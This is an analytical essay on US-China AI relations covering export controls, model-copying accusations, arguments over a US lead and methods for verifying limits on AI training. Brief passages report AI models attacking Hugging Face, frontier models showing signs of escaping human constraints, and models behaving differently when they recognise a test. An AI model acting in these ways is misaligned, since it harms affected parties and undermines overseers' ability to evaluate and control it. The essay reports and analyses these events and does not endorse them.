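The accusations of model copying mainly concern breaches of the American companies' terms of use, but they could do considerable harm to safety work because some of the accused companies are among those most involved in it. Z.AI, formerly Zhipu, was the only Chinese company to make the safety commitments in Seoul, and a co-founder of StepFun signed the scientists' Shanghai statement. American developers may now be more reluctant to discuss testing with the accused companies.

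The agencies also advise American companies to "subtly alter" the answers they give to suspected copiers. A Chinese laboratory that sent an American model thousands of questions to test its safety could look like a copier and might get deliberately worse answers without knowing it.

### How far behind China is

Lim and Kok describe China as "slightly behind" at the cutting edge. The American research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A gap of several months is still a reasonable estimate for publicly available models, but the leading American developers have stronger models that they have not released.

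The gap in chips is much larger. According to The Decoder, Anthropic cited an analysis in a policy paper that put Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026. That figure doesn't measure China's total computing power, because Chinese developers also use imported, rented and smuggled chips. Tarun Chhabra, who led the American delegation in Geneva in 2024 and later joined Anthropic, told the Senate that China "meaningfully lags only on compute" (Chhabra, 2025). Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in chips.

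Several things could explain how a country so short of chips can be only months behind in models. If the three agencies are right, copying accounts for a good part of it. Chinese engineers have also learned to train models with fewer chips, and the controls may not have had their full effect yet. These explanations have different consequences for policy. If copying matters most, for example, American companies could widen the gap by guarding access to their models, even without new chip controls.

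A single figure can also mislead. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, points out that one country could have the best model at mathematics while the other uses AI in more factories, hospitals and government offices. A few months' lead on a test may then have little military or economic importance, but it would matter a great deal if it allowed one side to break into the other's networks before anyone could repair them.

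### The case for a longer lead

Amodei made the best-known argument for combining export controls with safety in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026. The argument is roughly as follows.

1. AI has become dangerous enough that developers need more time to make it safe. An extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.
2. American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead. If they slow down more, Chinese developers will overtake them.
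3. A Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. China could dominate democracies militarily, and its developers would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent.
4. The United States can lengthen its lead by refusing to sell China powerful chips and chipmaking equipment, and by acting against smuggling and remote access.
5. Democratic governments should also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as this is possible and they can verify compliance.

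Amodei expects the restrictions to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). His company, Anthropic, had argued in a paper in May that democracies could have a "commanding lead" by 2028 if they tightened controls and disrupted distillation. A summary of the paper on the blog gu-log (2026) gives the target lead as 12 to 24 months and adds that such a lead would bring more leverage for safety dialogue with Chinese experts.

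If Amodei needs a year or two and the present lead is some months, slowing down without new restrictions would use up the lead before the work was finished. But tighter controls alone would hold China back without making American companies slow down, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic also compete with each other. Amodei accepts this, and his plan includes limits agreed among companies in democratic countries. Some of these limits would need government support.

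Amodei's claim that Chinese developers would take greater risks has some support. Two of them received failing grades for their safety practices in 2025, though partly because they disclosed little. But the incident that most alarmed him was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. Similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, and he admits that Anthropic is one of them.

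The weakest part of the argument is the idea that a stronger American position would make Beijing bargain. Amodei compares the talks he wants to the Cold War negotiations on limiting strategic arms, according to Radio France Internationale. Those negotiations began in 1969, when the Soviet Union had almost caught up with the United States in long-range missiles. Moscow had rejected an American plan for international control in 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. This one precedent proves little about AI, but it suggests that a rival is more willing to accept limits when it has nearly caught up.

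A growing American lead could even be dangerous, because Chinese leaders could see it as a reason to act before it was too late. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might act against Taiwan or American interests if it thought American companies were close to human-level AI.

### The case that controls look like containment

Critics of the controls argue that the United States cannot persuade Beijing to cooperate on safety while openly trying to keep China behind. According to the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, American concern shifted around 2021 and 2022 from the misuse of advanced AI in general to China in particular. The October 2022 controls followed. On this view, Chinese officials have reason to interpret any American warning about AI as an argument for holding China back.

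Calls to cooperate with China on AI and calls to contain it often come from the same people. Chhabra asked Chinese diplomats to discuss AI risks in 2024, and in 2025 told senators that American military and economic leadership might depend on winning at the AI frontier. Amodei asked for both cooperation and containment in one essay, which China's commerce ministry called "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator quoted by Global Times, found it contradictory to seek China's help in slowing AI while trying to widen the American lead.

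The suspicion extends beyond officials and state media. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, Zhang (2026) translates a widely read blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu fears that a few companies will keep the best AI for themselves, and he does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race", and American developers say much the same about competing with China. Engineers like Liu would be among the first to notice a dangerous failure in a Chinese model, so their distrust matters for any system of warnings between the two countries.

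The critics conclude that Beijing will keep information to itself. A Chinese company that reported a serious accident might give Washington grounds for a new restriction, or reveal a weakness to its competitors. The accusations of copying increase the risk because a detailed report could also show how the company had trained its model. American companies face less risk because China cannot cut them off from the chips they use.

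### Testing both arguments

Beijing will talk about AI safety, and even make modest promises, while the controls remain in force, which counts against the strongest form of the critics' argument. The three agencies made their accusations on 8 September 2026, and Amodei's essay appeared on the 12th. By the 26th, both governments had published their agreement to set up an incident channel. China had also attended the Bletchley summit two weeks after the October 2023 rule.

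Sun Chenghao, a Tsinghua University researcher quoted by Lim and Kok, argues that this is possible because a warning system requires the two sides only to accept that both are vulnerable, not to trust each other first. But promising to share warnings is much easier than disclosing something embarrassing, and neither government is known to have made such a disclosure through the channel. The critics could still be right about what happens after a real accident.

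Keeping chips out of the September talks probably left more room for AI safety than there was in Geneva. Stanciuc notes that Beijing has wanted to reopen the export controls more consistently than any other issue. George Chen of The Asia Group thinks the two countries can still cooperate on some common interests, although he told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. He expects more sensitive subjects, such as distillation, to wait for later meetings.

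The same decision leaves the argument about leverage untested. The controls can make Beijing bargain only if Washington is willing to relax them in return for something, and it refused to discuss them in Geneva and again in New York. Trump eased the ban on advanced chips as part of a trade negotiation, and China is not known to have promised anything on AI safety. Official talks resumed in 2026 after Washington had loosened the controls rather than tightened them, and after China had shown that it could use rare earths as leverage, though the new trade truce and a different president may better explain why talks resumed.

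Americans also disagree about whether the controls preserve the US lead. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* describes one camp that wants to keep American technology at home and another that would sell it widely because it fears strict controls will push rivals to build something better. China's small orders for the H200 give the second camp some support, since Chinese companies already seem to be planning for a future without Nvidia. However, the small orders also suggest that offering chips would no longer win much cooperation from China.

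In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), the law professor Peter Salib argues that China will never accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States should threaten to use the controls to throttle China's progress in order to get a deal that slows both countries. His proposal fits the record better than seeking a permanent lead, because it would give Beijing something to gain by agreeing. But it would also require Chinese leaders to believe that Washington would hold back once they complied. They have little reason to expect any American policy on chips to last, since the United States blocked the H20, allowed it again within months and then offered a chip nearly seven times as powerful.

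## Verification, secrecy and the dispute over whether talks help

Any deal that slowed AI in both countries would need a way to catch cheating, and the United States and China have not agreed on one. When an interviewer asked Vice President Vance about pausing dangerous AI development, he said he did not know, because China might carry on. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a technical proposal for monitoring data centres, quotes the remark.

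### Why AI is harder to check than missiles

After the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. They could check what left the factories without learning how to build it. It also helped that missiles are large and that each can be in only one place at a time.

An AI model is a file, and one with a trillion weights of two bytes each fits on a two-terabyte portable drive. A government could delete a forbidden model in front of inspectors and keep a copy in another building. Most proposals therefore try to control chips, which are harder to make and hide.

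But inspectors can't see from the outside what chips are doing. The same chips can train a new model, answer users' questions with an existing one or forecast the weather. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, doubt that inspectors could use measurements such as power use to tell these activities apart if a government were trying to deceive them.

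Inspectors could learn more by reading a company's code, training data and records, but these are what a rival would most like to steal. American agencies already accuse Chinese developers of copying American models using only the models' answers, so those agencies are unlikely to want Chinese inspectors to have access to the weights.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four questions: whether the declared models came from the training that the company reported, whether they pass the agreed tests, whether the reported work accounts for all the computing in known data centres, and whether there are any hidden data centres. A party that wants to cheat needs to evade only the weakest of these checks.

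### What each method would find and expose

| Method | What it could find | What it would expose | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips on site and installing cameras | Missing or undeclared chips | The size and layout of the site, but no code | Ready, if governments allow access |
| Satellite images | Large undeclared data centres | Nothing inside the building | Ready |
| Chips that report their location | Chips that someone has moved | Their approximate position | Needs better protection against tampering |
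| Repeating a sample of the declared work | False records of what the chips did | Code and data, to a computer both sides trust | Nobody has built such a computer |
| Devices that record traffic between chips | Secret training in a known data centre | Possibly the model itself | Needs more research |
| Shared test methods | Nothing alone, but they make results comparable | The tests, which a developer could train a model to pass | Partly ready |
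| Outside evaluators | Dangerous abilities in a particular model | The model's behaviour, and its weights if security fails | Possible now, with weak guarantees |
| Whistleblowers and staff interviews | Any violation that employees know about | Whatever they reveal | Ready, but hard to rely on |

Counting advanced AI chips is the most practical place to start verification, because a few companies dominate the supply. TSMC makes almost all of the chips, and only three firms make the special memory they need. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude in *How to Catch a GPU* that governments could track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

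Finding the chips that companies already own is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten cite research by Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It could attribute another 1.12 million only to China as a whole. Epoch AI has also identified data centres that house 15% of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

Monitoring built into the chips could show the most, but both sides would have to trust the chipmaker. A Chinese company would have good reason to see an American chip that reports on its user as a back door, and in 2025 Beijing questioned Nvidia about the security of its H20 chip. *Fingerprinting* tries to avoid this problem by recording the data that flows in and out of a group of chips, without relying on a processor that both sides must trust. Inspectors would still have to analyse the recording.

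Some cloud customers already use chips that can prove what software they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that the gap between this commercial security and what a treaty needs is "substantial but is narrowing". A cloud provider mainly has to guard against hackers, whereas a treaty would have to work even when a government that wants to cheat has physical possession of the chips.

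Limiting the connections between chips might be simpler. Slow links would hinder training, which requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, but would still let the chips answer users, since an answer is only a little text. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. Inspectors could check the links without seeing any code. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, included such limits in its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The limits would become less effective as developers learned to train models with less communication between chips.

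Outside evaluators would need to know that the model they are testing is the one the company uses. Scher and Thiergart suggest running the model in a sealed part of a chip that accepts only code both sides have approved. The evaluators would see the results but not the weights, and the company would not see the test questions. Simple versions of this setup may be available soon, but today's chips might not withstand an attack by a government.

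The tests are also unreliable, partly because some models behave differently when they recognise a test. At a Brookings discussion in October 2026, reported by China Daily, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested this problem as a subject for technical exchanges between the two countries. He argued that such exchanges could improve safety without requiring either side to accept limits. They would also give both sides some of the shared methods that any later inspection would need.

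Whistleblowing requires no new technology, but an engineer who told the other country about a violation could be prosecuted for spying unless the agreement protected such reports. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other side's permission, but a government that detects one this way may not want to reveal how it knows.

Both main studies conclude that much of the technology needs years of work. Scher and Thiergart hope that physical access can often make up for this, since an inspector in a data centre can replace some of the missing devices. Such inspections would make the politics harder, because Americans would be inspecting Alibaba's data centres and Chinese inspectors would be inspecting Microsoft's.

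### Checking a limit on training

The two governments could pledge that nobody in either country would train a model with more than 10^27 operations. That limit is ten times the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order, and two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above it. Some developers may already have exceeded it.

An H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can perform about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40% of that rate during training, the time a secret data centre would need to break the pledge can be estimated from its size.

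| H100 chips | Power | Time to reach 10^27 | Time to reach 10^25 | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | About 790 years | About 8 years | A 12-metre container with ordinary cooling |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | About 79 years | 9.5 months | Cooling like that of a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | About 8 years | 29 days | A large cooling plant, unusual for the size of the building |
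| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | 9.5 months | 3 days | A very large site that is difficult to hide |

The pledge looks fairly easy to check at 10^27. Anyone breaking it would need about 80,000 chips to get results within a year, and satellites are good at finding much smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which a computer program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four of the smaller ones. Nobody in that test was trying to hide, though, and they do not rule out a determined government concealing 10,000 to 100,000 chips. It could also spread the work over ten sites of 10,000 chips each, if the connections between them were good enough.

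The limit would probably have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less computing. If the limit were 10^25 operations, a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building could break the pledge in under a year. The Institute's draft treaty sets its ban at 10^24, which the same chips could exceed in a month.

Cheating inside a known data centre might be easier. If a country declared two million H100s and ran them at a constant rate, they would perform about 2.5 × 10^28 operations a year, so a secret run of 10^27 operations would use only 4% of that total. Inspectors would have to account for more than 96% of the work to rule out such a run, or more than 99.96% if the limit were 10^25. Baker and colleagues warn that methods based on samples and estimates may not distinguish small violations from ordinary error.

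Even full compliance with a limit on computing operations might not make anyone safer. Such a limit is attractive mainly because operations are easier to measure than danger. A developer could stay below it and still produce a model that is very good at hacking. Scher and Thiergart note that governments may also need to control what developers do after the main training run, since later training and heavier use of computing can make a model more capable.

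### Different meanings of safety

The two sides can agree on a numerical limit on computing without agreeing on what they fear, while most other agreements would need to define the danger. In English-language debates, AI safety usually refers to loss of control, or to misuse such as a terrorist asking a model for help with a biological weapon. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in Chinese rules on AI it also covers political content and state security.

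The two countries may disagree about what counts as an AI safety problem. If someone used an American model to make a convincing video of Xi announcing his resignation, Beijing might well call it a serious AI safety incident, while many Americans would call it satire. A joint safety test could measure whether a model explains how to make nerve gas, or whether it discusses the Tiananmen Square protests of 1989. The American government could share methods for the first test but would not want to help improve the second.

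*How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026, in Chinese) shows how broad the Chinese idea of AI risk is. The essay appeared on 16 November under the name Qing Yuan in Qiushi, the Communist Party's main theory journal. One paragraph covers faked recordings of political leaders, altered historical footage, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. It then warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals people did not expect and might even threaten human survival.

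According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Sheehan considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post notes that some readers took the essay as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. Qiushi's website did repeat the warning on 27 November, in a shorter article drawn from the essay. At the least, Chinese officials can now raise the danger without seeming to borrow an American idea.

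The essay's recommendations are less encouraging. It calls for red lines and systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, but not for slowing AI down. Without naming countries, it says some have damaged the trust needed for work on military AI and joint risk assessment by repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. It also recommends starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Bessent wants to start with incidents that affect national security, so the two governments could disagree about what to discuss first even if both took extreme risks seriously.

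One passage in the essay comes closer to the American agenda. It says that a single flaw in widely used open models harmed companies in dozens of countries in 2026, and that differences in how governments report such flaws delayed the response. Officials could agree to share warnings about software flaws without settling what "safety" means.

At the UN Security Council in September, Yoshua Bengio asked for a common definition of AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The definition would be easiest to write as a list of specific events, such as a model entering a computer network without permission. The list could then leave out political content without either side giving up its own use of the word "incident".

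### Nobody is responsible for the whole subject

| Part of the subject | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the 2026 talks | Treasury Department | Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiators |
| Diplomacy and UN texts | State Department | Foreign ministry |
| Testing models before release | Companies, with some help from a government centre | The CAC, for services open to the public |
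| Trade in chips and materials | Commerce Department | Commerce ministry |
| Military use | Pentagon | Central Military Commission |
| Unreleased models | Private companies | Companies and state-backed laboratories |

The wrong people attended the Geneva meeting in 2024, but a deeper mismatch is that the two governments have different powers over AI companies. An agreement to test models before release would naturally involve the CAC, but no American regulator has similar powers. Bessent could promise to share test results and then find the companies unwilling. Chinese leaders could probably order their companies to take part, whereas an American president would need the companies' consent, a new law or emergency powers like the ones Biden used to require reports.

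Privately owned facilities can still be inspected. The United States and China both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which international inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. But that treaty took years to negotiate, and the US Congress had to pass a law to carry it out.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggests a more modest solution in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026). The governments would name the departments responsible, decide which incidents require a warning, and hold regular meetings between officials and technical experts. Sun expects this would mean coordinating several departments on each side.

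Secrecy within the Soviet government did not prevent agreement during the Cold War. At the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, a Soviet general asked an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet civilians, who were not supposed to know about them. The talks still produced a treaty in 1972. However, both governments at least controlled the missiles they were discussing.

### What Washington has ruled out

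The Trump administration has also limited what kind of agreement is possible. In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, Trump rejected any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI. Borenstein (2026), in *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*, reports that he also compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and said both came from the same people. Less than an hour earlier, Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "responsible pacing" of AI. He also said the leading countries must share information on new safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026).

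Michael Kratsios gave the Security Council a more precise version the next day. He argued that there were no grounds for pausing the technology or limiting it through new global structures, and that countries should instead build their own ability to understand and use it, according to Anadolu Agency's *US Official Opposes Global Control of "Super AI"* (2026, in Turkish). The US had taken a similar position in June, when Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, presented a declaration urging governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

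These statements rule out an international inspectorate for AI like the one for nuclear energy. They do not clearly rule out bilateral inspections like those under the 1987 missile treaty. On 20 November Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs notes. But a limit on training would conflict with Kratsios's position even without a global body, because it would restrict the technology itself.

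The United States refuses international oversight of AI, but the Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as "not opposed" to it within a UN framework. Beijing risks little by taking this position while Washington refuses, and China is not known to have invited foreign inspectors into its own data centres. If Washington agreed to such oversight, Chinese officials would have to show how much of it they would accept.

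### The case against talking

Because a verified agreement is so far away, critics question whether talks are worth having. Some fear that China will learn too much from them, a concern the British MP Bob Seely raised before the Bletchley summit. The worry is reasonable, because explaining how to test a model's hacking skills can also teach someone how to improve them.

Kyle Chan of Brookings offers a partial answer, which he calls "selective sharing". The two sides would start by sharing a little information about incidents, some of it already public, and share more over time. Critics can fairly reply that officials don't need a meeting to exchange public information. But in a meeting, officials could also learn how the other side interprets an incident, which the public record often doesn't show.

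Another objection is that talks will slow the United States down. Trump has called existential fears about AI a conspiracy to help China catch up. The present dialogue does not ask either country to slow down, so this is a weak argument against it. Kratsios has a stronger objection, because he worries about where the dialogue could lead. Each small agreement makes the next easier to propose, and many supporters do hope for limits eventually. But an American government can stop at any point, just as the Trump administration dropped Biden's AI policies.

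The talks may also help China's image. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that China is campaigning diplomatically, at the UN and elsewhere, to present itself as the responsible AI power. Beijing certainly values the publicity. But China founded its World AI Cooperation Organization without the United States, and American refusals at the UN probably help its image more than a closed meeting of engineers would.

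James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, objects to treating AI as arms control. Asked whether it was a suitable framework at this stage, he said, "The short answer is no." The two countries see the risks differently, and negotiators lack the data they would need. He prefers to discuss standards, principles and guidelines. Given the problems with verification, he is probably right about a near-term treaty. But the lack of data is also a reason to begin technical work, because nobody will collect it otherwise.

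### The case for talking

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argues that the talks serve American interests. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow 2026), she says that talking gives the United States "visibility" into where China is going with AI and what has gone wrong there. Without it, she argues, Americans would lose a chance to understand China's vulnerabilities and even "how to exploit it".

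This argument should appeal to sceptics in Washington, but Chinese officials can read it too. If they think the Americans have come to look for weaknesses, they will send people who know little or say little. The argument works better for information that both sides gain from sharing, such as how a test environment failed to contain a model.

Supporters also point to the Cold War. Kelly and colleagues want the two governments to get used to talking before a crisis. Zhou Bo, a researcher at Tsinghua, thinks dialogue is especially important because people know so little about the harm AI could do, and uncertainty makes them more afraid. The critics' best answer is that China has often refused to take calls during a crisis. Washington and Moscow also had decades to develop their methods, and their missiles changed more slowly than AI does.

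Baker and colleagues point out that the Cuban missile crisis led fairly quickly to cooperation between bitter rivals. If a serious AI accident had the same effect, leaders would want verification equipment they could use at once, and they would have few options if nobody had built it or tested whether it could be cheated.

American and Chinese engineers could start testing inspection methods on a model that anyone can download. One team would train it further in a small data centre and try to hide part of the work, and the other team would try to find the hidden part. Most of the risk of leaks would be removed because neither side would have to reveal a valuable model. However, both would learn something about how to deceive an inspector.
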